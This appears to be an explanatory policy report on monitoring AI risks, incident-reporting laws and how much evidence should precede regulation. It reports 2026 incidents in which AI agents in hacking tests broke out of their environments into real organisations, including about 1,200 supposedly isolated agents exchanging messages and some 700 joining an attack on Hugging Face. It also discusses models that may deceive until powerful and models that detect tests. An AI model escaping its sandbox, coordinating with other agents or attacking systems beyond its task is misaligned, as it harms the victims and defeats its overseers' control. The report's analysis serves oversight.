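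A sign can change an estimate without changing the decision. In the invented example, preventing loss of control is worthwhile when its probability is above 1%, so a government starting at 4% should act whether the estimate moves to 22% or 2%. A safety test with a 10% chance of lowering the estimate to 0.5%, and otherwise leaving it near 4.4%, would change the estimate much less on average. But it would be more useful to that government, because a good result would let it skip prevention.

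### Dangers that leave little evidence

All these methods depend on existing knowledge, which Casper and colleagues argue is biased in several ways. For example, companies choose what to disclose. Until about 2020 they commonly published the code and methods behind their best systems, but they have since become more selective. Outsiders may give a danger low priority because the company that found it did not disclose it.

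Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can fairly easily check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group and train it not to, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found such prejudice in models trained to avoid open insults. Even when a test exists, it may measure the wrong thing. A 2024 review of safety tests found that many mostly reflected a model's general capabilities.

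Harms without a precedent are easy to neglect, as with the space shuttle Challenger, because there are no past cases to count. A monitoring programme based on past incidents would therefore miss them. OpenAI's criteria, however, include a "net new" requirement, which favours dangers that existing tools could not produce. A programme based only on these criteria would miss many familiar dangers that AI makes worse.

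AI researchers are also a narrow group. Most are men, and they work in a small number of countries. Western research on fairness often concentrates on race and gender, but in India caste and religion also matter, and the country has 22 official languages. A test designed in California might miss a model treating people differently because their surnames suggest their caste. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which performance was a far more common value than users' rights or ethical principles. Safety research has grown since then, so the balance may have improved.

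Many researchers also depend on the industry they study. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues criticise the seventeen scholars for not disclosing in their article that five of them had ties to companies. Readers should have known about these ties, even though they don't make the scholars' arguments wrong.

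In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think safety researchers concentrate too much on what models could do and too little on how criminals actually use them. They also note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, relies on news reports, so it mostly contains cases that journalists found interesting. Researchers may know too little about both hidden dangers inside companies and ordinary misuse outside them.

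### Are some risks too speculative to rank?

Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but its course already determined whether it would hit, and more observations soon showed that it almost certainly wouldn't. Kapoor and Narayanan consider nuclear war different because its probability depends mainly on events that haven't happened yet, and further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

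Of the AI risks they discuss, they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative. This is when an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions. They argue that organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get a more powerful job. If AI develops this way, they would give priority to inequality, job losses, surveillance and concentration of power, which have precedents in earlier technologies.

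They give several reasons for not simply multiplying a speculative probability by an enormous loss. There is no past data or precise model from which to calculate the probability, and personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are also uncertain. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might make it easier to control, but would also concentrate power. They also argue that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

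The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the category in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, pointing out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. New facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could change those estimates, just as new facts about AI could change estimates of misalignment. The group accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but regards this as a difference of degree.

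The AI Futures Project also argues that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if "speculative" were a meaningful category. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some people expected the new coronavirus to keep spreading exponentially, while others thought this relied on too many unproven assumptions and trusted that the world usually changes slowly. It argues that people should have acted on their best guess, and that being very uncertain is no reason to act as if they were certain they were safe.

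The coronavirus is an imperfect comparison because by then it had killed thousands of people and reached many countries, while nobody has observed the beginnings of a misalignment catastrophe in the same way. The group also anticipates the objection that it picked a fear that came true over others that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It replies that it is only asking people to use judgement and weigh risks and benefits. That reply is fair, but it leaves open how much weight a very uncertain estimate should get.

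The distinction between speculative and other risks seems too sharp, but it raises the useful question of how much people could learn before they have to decide. Kapoor and Narayanan define a speculative risk as one where research might resolve the uncertainty, which makes such risks well suited to monitoring. They also support early warning systems and more research, so the AI Futures Project goes too far in reading them as advising policymakers not to focus on these risks.

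The asteroid comparison also makes learning about AI risk look easier than it is. Astronomers knew which measurements they needed and had years to make them. AI researchers haven't agreed on an observation that would show the risk of misalignment is zero. Good behaviour in minor tasks would reassure Kapoor and Narayanan, but the AI Futures Project worries about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. This is better than watching behaviour alone, provided the developers can understand what they find.

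## What is monitored now, and does it find dangers in time?

Companies, governments and volunteers monitor AI in four main ways: testing models before release, watching how people use them afterwards, collecting reports of things that have gone wrong, and having government specialists run their own tests. These methods provide fairly good evidence of what a model can do, but much poorer evidence of what it does in use. In 2026 they failed to catch several break-ins by AI agents as they happened. In one case the victim noticed before the developer did, and in others outsiders learned of the break-ins only after about three months or longer.

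### Tests before release

A capability test gives a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and records whether it succeeds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares what developers have promised to do with the results. In the policies METR studied, each developer names dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or automating AI research, and commits to testing whether its models are approaching them. When a model gets close, the developer promises to protect the model's weights better against theft and add safeguards to the released product.

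Tests of a model's abilities can give the earliest warning of any kind of monitoring, because a developer can run them before anyone outside the company has used the model. A high score is strong evidence that the model has the ability being tested, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't. The testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

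Tests can also become too easy to measure the most capable models. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

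Such a test is still of some use. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can do four hours of skilled hacking, a result of "at least 16 hours" is enough to show that the safeguards are required. But the test can no longer show which of two strong models is more capable, or how fast models are improving, so it could miss the kind of sudden jump that makes the evidence dilemma difficult.

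Writing longer tasks is slow. If the time horizon doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, it would grow in a year from 16 hours to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each of many such tasks to find out how long they take. By the time the new tasks were ready, they might be too easy for the latest models.

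Testing can itself be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, and so did break-ins by Anthropic's models at three other organisations. A realistic hacking test needs a capable model, suitable tools and something to attack, so a mistake in the barriers around it can be serious. In the formula for the value of monitoring, m stood for the cost of tests, staff and reports, but for this kind of test it should also include the expected cost of accidents.

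### Watching systems in use

After release, a developer can search its records for signs of misuse, close the accounts responsible and warn others. These records provide evidence of what people and models do in real use, which no laboratory test can provide. But the developer sees only what passes through its own computers. It may see a request for a persuasive letter without learning that someone used the letter to cheat a pensioner. If it has published a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees nothing. Slow harms, such as students learning less, may not be visible in any single conversation.

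Rare dangers are hard to find even in complete records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company screens 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them are dangerous. Its software catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. That makes about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged conversation in 1,100 is dangerous. The company then needs a second check, by people or by a better program, which will also make mistakes.

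Nobody knows these error rates well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2026, in AI 800-4, that validated methods for observing deployed AI systems are lacking. A method is validated by checking its results against cases where the right answer is known. Without such checks, if a company announces that it stopped 500 attempts at fraud last month, outsiders can't tell whether it caught most of the attempts made or one in a hundred.

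One way to estimate what a monitor misses is to plant known cases and count how many it finds. Another, which ecologists use to count fish, is to have two teams search the same records separately. If one team finds 40 dangerous cases, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so they have probably missed about 10. The estimate will be too low if some cases are so well hidden that both teams tend to miss them, which is likely when a person or a model is trying to avoid detection.

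### Databases and government institutes

Public databases collect reports of harms from many companies, including small ones whose systems no specialist has tested. The OECD's incident monitor searches the news automatically for reports, while the AI Incident Database relies more on people who submit cases and editors who check them. Both are useful for spotting a type of harm that keeps recurring, but a near miss inside a company is unlikely to appear in either until somebody publishes it.

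The totals in AI incident databases are also hard to interpret. If journalists become twice as likely to report AI incidents while the true number falls by a quarter, the database will show an increase of 50%. A government that treated the total as a measure of danger would conclude that the danger was growing.

Some companies voluntarily promise to report serious incidents, but the promises vary. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company had said it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk to the public that the company had not reduced. That promise depends on the company's judgement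 of a model's capabilities, so it wouldn't necessarily apply when an agent did something harmful.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. They can run the same tests on models from rival companies, which no single developer is well placed to do. But an institute that tests a finished model for a few weeks may learn little about how the company itself uses it, or about accidents during training. The institutes' access also depends largely on developers' cooperation. Casper and colleagues noted in February 2025 that Britain had so far passed no law to regulate AI.

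### Fifteen measures, then and now

Casper and colleagues also listed fifteen measures governments could take to get more evidence about AI, and checked which ones seven governments had adopted. The European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States and Britain had each adopted only one in full, an AI institute. The table compares the EU and the United States as they were then with two state laws passed since, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The state entries are an interpretation of the two laws and apply only to the largest developers.

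| Measure | EU, February 2025 | US, February 2025 | California, late 2026 | Illinois, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Registration of models | Yes | Partial, proposed | No | Developers only |
| Basic information about models | Yes | No | Partial | Partial |
| Internal risk assessments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent risk assessments | Partial | No | Partial | Partial |
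| Plans to reduce risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on use after release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Security measures | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power used | Partial | Partial, proposed | No | No |
| Shutdown procedures | Partial | No | No | No |
| Access to the documents | Partial | No | Partial | Partial |
| Comparison of documents in court | No | No | No | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Partial | No | In a separate law | No |
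| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Yes, but narrow | Yes, but narrow |

American companies now have to document much more than they did in early 2025. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes New York's required frameworks and release reports as identical to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and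 Massachusetts.

Neither state law in the table requires regular reports on how people use a model after release or what effects it has. A developer has to publish what it expected to happen and report certain disasters, but it doesn't have to report most other things that happen after release. That gap is especially unfortunate if Gans is right that many harms can be discovered only through use.

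The states differ on outside checks. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 to examine whether they have followed the law and their own frameworks. This is different from assessing how dangerous their models are. California does not require developers to involve outside evaluators, but they must disclose how far they did so. Two laws California passed in September 2026 regulate who may carry out an audit but do not require developers to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. New York dropped audits and whistleblower protection from its final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports.

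Europe still has the broadest rules, though some have yet to take effect. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028, so Europe will wait longer for some evidence about discrimination and other everyday harms.

Eleven of the fifteen measures concern documents because, as Casper and colleagues explain, companies can have a legal reason not to keep them. A company that writes down a danger may have to produce the document in court, so lawyers often advise companies to be careful about what engineers put in emails. If the law requires every developer to keep the same records, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping none, and courts and the public can compare its precautions with those of its competitors. This argument depends on somebody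 reading the documents, but no government in the 2025 table had given its courts the power to make that comparison.

### Who must report an incident, and how fast

The three American laws apply to "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The transparency section of New York's law takes effect a year later, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

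| Law | First report goes to | Deadline for the first report | In force in mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | No |
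| Illinois's SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours after reasonable belief | No |

All three states also require a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code sets its deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

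Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois deadline begins to apply. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act takes effect in January 2027, while the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists incident reporting under January 2028. The act's section on incidents has no start date of its own.

The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm:

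- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

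The Illinois definition uses almost the same words. An agent could break into a company's computers and read confidential files, and the developer wouldn't have to tell either state as long as nobody was hurt and the agent hadn't deceived its developer. These laws would work well for counting disasters, but they are much less suited to collecting near misses, which would be more useful for preventing them.

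Reporting deadlines also differ in when they start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but the law doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less room to put off a conclusion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's rule.

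But with either kind of deadline, a company has fewer to meet if it looks for incidents less often. A developer that examines its agents' activity every day will discover more incidents than one that examines it once a quarter. OpenAI has asked California to address part of this problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

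The penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Large developers have yearly revenue above $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines don't apply to them. Illinois allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

### SB 53 in its first year

Of the three American laws, only SB 53 has a year of practice behind it. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. On this account, the law is meant to help lawmakers write better laws later, so it could succeed even if it prevented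 no accidents.

It is too early to say whether California's rules are producing enough evidence. Singer and colleagues say the state is still answering basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They add that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and improve its capacity to evaluate models. Mondaq noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was telling companies whom to contact in the meantime.

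The public can learn very little from the incident reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but if companies report only two or three incidents a year, other developers can't learn from an anonymous total what went wrong or how to avoid it. The reporting law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention other developers or the victims.

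### Four incidents from 2026

The table lists four incidents, or groups of incidents, from 2026 that show how long detection and disclosure can take. The list is incomplete, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A date marked "by" is the latest date on which the developer could have found out, but the developer may have known much earlier.

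| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned | Delay from event to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini | May | By September | Confirmed in September | At least 93 days |
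| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September (the government) | 84 days |

The break-in at Hugging Face has the shortest delay because the company noticed it itself. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated afterwards and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. It seems a monitoring system could have detected that much traffic at the time, though this is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it had linked its agents to the break-in.

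Anthropic's case is a different kind of failure, because the tests used to measure a danger were causing one. The company said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, and that the problem went back to April. The people relying on these tests therefore did not disclose the problem publicly for at least three months. They may not have known about it, since they could have mistaken the break-ins for normal test results.

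The length of a delay is not enough to judge a developer. The government learned of the incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. If the developer found out on day 80, it took four days to report the incident, which would meet a 15-day deadline but miss a 72-hour one. If it found out on day 2, it took 82 days, which would miss both. The first scenario calls for better detection, and the second for stricter enforcement.

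Gemini's delay is harder to interpret because a company may take time to confirm what others already suspect. Even so, a gap of at least 93 days between an event and its confirmation is more than six times California's deadline and more than thirty times New York's.

### Which laws applied?

New York's and Illinois's reporting duties were not yet in force for any of the four. No federal law required a report, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). That leaves California's and the European Union's rules as the ones that could have required a report.

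SB 53 was in force throughout, but it probably didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The only category that might fit is deception of the developer, and a lawyer could argue either side. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But somebody would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

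California officials seem to have thought the law was too narrow. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's reporting threshold as high. In September, Governor Newsom asked for proposals to extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The recommendations published in November would widen incident reporting.

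Even if a reporting rule had covered the attack, its deadline would have come too late to help anyone stop it. Counting from 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and a 72-hour deadline on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Only OpenAI's or Hugging Face's own monitoring could have worked quickly enough.

The European rules come closer to covering these cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code of practice, and its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit a break-in better than any of California's categories. It is less clear whether each incident was serious enough to require a report, or how the duty applies to a model that a company is still testing. The European Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, after at least three of the four incidents had begun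 or ended. Companies would send their reports to regulators, so a company may have reported an incident without the public knowing.

None of the three American laws specifically requires a developer to tell the victim. If an incident like the one at the Australian portal happened again, the developer could report it to California on time and Australia might still not be told. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may fill the gap when somebody has taken personal information, but they help less when an agent has entered a system and nobody is sure what it did there.

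### In time for what?

Whether a warning comes in time depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. All four warnings came too late to prevent the break-ins, but they may have come early enough to prevent something worse, such as a more capable agent attacking a hospital or a power grid.

The incidents could have been more useful in this way if companies had learned from one another. If Anthropic had noticed its first break-in when it happened in April and reported it within 15 days, the report would have arrived by 15 May at the latest, eight weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would then have had time to check its own tests for similar weaknesses. But SB 53 might not have required such a report, and even if it had, the report would have gone to a state office with no duty to tell OpenAI.

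These cases can't show what share of dangerous events monitoring detects, because an incident that nobody noticed can't appear in the table. They also can't show how often monitoring raises false alarms, because companies have little reason to publish them. The formula's detection rate s and false alarm rate f therefore remain largely unknown, even for a danger that has now occurred several times. A developer could start measuring both now, without waiting for another break-in, by planting realistic test cases among the agents' ordinary work.

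## How much evidence should be needed before AI is restricted?

With better monitoring, a government would learn sooner what a new model can do. It would still have to decide whether those capabilities justified restricting the model, and people who agree about monitoring disagree sharply about this. Some think stricter rules should require stronger evidence. Some would put off bans but immediately require companies to produce evidence. Others would strengthen society's defences and leave developers mostly alone. Still others would restrict AI before there is proof if the harm could be permanent.

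### A model that can break into computers

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a useful test of these views. The main works behind these views predate the model, so what each implies for its release must be inferred.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber danger. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file.

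OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned a broad release, but Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computers.

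In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an independent test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which used a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful run by GPT-6 Astra typically cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

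AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The network had automated protection but no people defending it, its software lacked recent updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. So the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-run company. But if Sol faced the same weaknesses, the test is good evidence that Astra was much more capable than Sol.

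A government thinking of blocking Astra would also have to consider models it could not block. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that lag held, an open model as capable as Astra would appear around January 2027.

### Stronger evidence for stricter rules

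A doctor needs better evidence to justify surgery than to justify a blood test, because unnecessary surgery does more damage. In September 2024, Bommasani and sixteen colleagues applied the same principle to AI. They argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". A ban has drawbacks as soon as it takes effect, and it will bring little benefit if the danger turns out to be small.

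In the meantime, the scholars call for an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of misuse. They also want researchers and policymakers to draw up a "blueprint" that matches possible discoveries to possible responses. People who disagree about how likely a large cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if a model proved able to carry one out.

To decide whether a danger justifies a new rule, the scholars would look at its marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond existing technology. If a chatbot gives burglars the same advice as a search engine, restricting the chatbot will prevent few burglaries. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, also relies on marginal risk but defines it more strictly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that made ordinary hacking ten times cheaper could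 add a large marginal risk by the scholars' definition but might add none by Casado's, because hacking is an old danger that governments already have laws against.

Casado argues that predictions of harm from AI have often been wrong. People called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but he thinks far more powerful models have since had little effect on security. Others predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 American presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful example of this. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, concludes in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* that governments should enforce existing criminal and consumer law against people who misuse AI, and write new laws only where existing ones fall short.

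Casado has openly acknowledged his stake in the outcome. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist like him is clearly biased and should be a voice in the debate but not drive it, although he had been driving the debate over SB 1047.

Marginal risk is hard to measure because the result depends on what a model is compared with. Suppose each new model makes attacks 20% more effective than the one before. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor may never see a reason to act, yet after ten models attacks are about six times as effective. The scholars avoid this problem by comparing AI with older technologies such as search engines. But when a regulator is deciding whether to block a particular model, it also matters what criminals could use instead.

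The best reply to this view is that the evidence it requires may not exist until people have been hurt. Casper and colleagues point out that any forecast of future marginal risk will be somewhat speculative, so a government that insists on knowing the risk before acting could wait indefinitely. Transformer observed that many of those calling for evidence-based policy in 2024 already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, and understood them to be implying that policy should ignore such risks until researchers learned more.

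The scholars have partly accepted this criticism. Writing again in July 2025 with three new co-authors, all seventeen acknowledged that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They also observed that fields accept different kinds of evidence. Health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. If a government may use forecasts and laboratory tests for AI too, a high standard of evidence doesn't have to mean waiting until people are harmed.

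The evidence of Astra's new capability was strong, but AISI did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker, which is closer to marginal risk. Some evidence of harm emerged that autumn. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not name the models involved. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But defenders can repair a flaw once it is disclosed, so the disclosures alone do not show that damage occurred.

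Bommasani and colleagues would probably have supported a staged release with full disclosure of the tests, but wanted more evidence before a ban. Casado would probably have opposed a ban unless someone could show that Astra created a new class of danger. A program that finds unknown flaws and exploits them by itself for a few hundred dollars might be one, though he could answer that companies have faced skilled hackers for decades.

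### Rules that produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues think that whether a government should demand strong evidence before regulating AI depends on the kind of rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they see ignorance as a reason to adopt process regulation, because if developers don't have to test their models or report what they find, the evidence that would justify a stricter rule may never appear.

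Casper and colleagues' argument depends on how much harm a mistaken rule would do. Suppose a government regulates every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is an imperfect sign of danger. A ban on releasing those models could keep useful and harmless products off the market if the limit is badly chosen. If developers only have to register the models, some companies will fill in forms unnecessarily. Casper and colleagues regard this extra paperwork as practically negligible next to the large-scale risks of AI.

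Process rules also don't require officials to decide in advance which dangers are real. A duty to report serious incidents can reveal fraud, discrimination or an escaped AI agent, so people with different worries can support it. All fifteen measures on Casper and colleagues' list are process rules.

Casper and colleagues also accuse some of the scholars who asked for more evidence of hiding a reason to want delay. They say that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, who were listed by university, also had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their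 personal views, but it didn't name the authors or the companies. The July 2025 article named many of its authors' company ties.

The ties are weak evidence that companies shaped the 2024 article's conclusions, because the article favoured transparency and monitoring, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny might not want.

The two groups still disagree about emphasis, but both now want some process rules before the evidence is complete. In 2024 the scholars thought transparency requirements would help, but wanted further study of who should be covered and what they should disclose. Casper and colleagues thought the scholars' plans were so vague that others could use similar arguments to stall. By July 2025 the scholars wanted governments to require more disclosure from major AI companies, and they cited Casper and colleagues' paper.

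Critics of process rules object to the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to meet the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments. That is a fair answer for OpenAI or Google, but a weaker one for a small company that has made no such promise and has no compliance department.

Another objection is that documentation requirements lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that any bans would come about because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer if the information is balanced. But most of the required documents would record dangers, and no one would have to record the discoveries or businesses that a restriction might prevent. Officials could therefore see many more reasons to restrict AI than to leave it alone.

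*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raises a deeper objection, that the usual methods of managing risk suit older software, which engineers built to precise specifications. Generative AI's dangers are harder to list in advance, it says, because the technology keeps adapting and interacts with people in complicated ways. If so, a developer could carefully assess the dangers it understood and still miss the most important one. This is a serious problem for risk assessments, but less of one for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which don't require anyone to predict what will go wrong.

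In Astra's case, Casper and colleagues would probably have wanted the law to require much of what OpenAI chose to do. OpenAI tested the model under its own framework, applied its own definition of Critical and decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. AISI published the Zero Energy result three months later. A law could have required an independent assessment before release, but a minister who had seen every test result on 1 September would still have had to decide whether to allow the release.

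### Strengthening defences instead of restricting developers

Kapoor and Narayanan would spend less effort on that choice and more on making society harder to attack. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against what they call "extraordinary" intervention. They name three marks of it: restricting an activity because of expected but undemonstrated harm, limiting the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. They think a measure with more of these marks should need a stronger case.

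A government order blocking Astra would probably have had at least two of these marks. Researchers had demonstrated what the model could do, but not the damage it would cause in use. The order would also have restricted OpenAI and its customers, most of whom did not intend to attack anyone. Whether it had the third would depend on whether a president issued it alone or under a law passed by a legislature.

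Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Governments have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons because making one requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no similar obstacle to building AI, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep criminals from getting a dangerous ability, a government might therefore have to restrict open models, then license access to closed ones, and eventually control what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour restriction where they would stop.

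They would spend the money on defences. In computer security, that means helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses, and paying experts to report flaws. In biology, it means checking orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances. Most of this would be useful even if the danger from AI turned out to be small.

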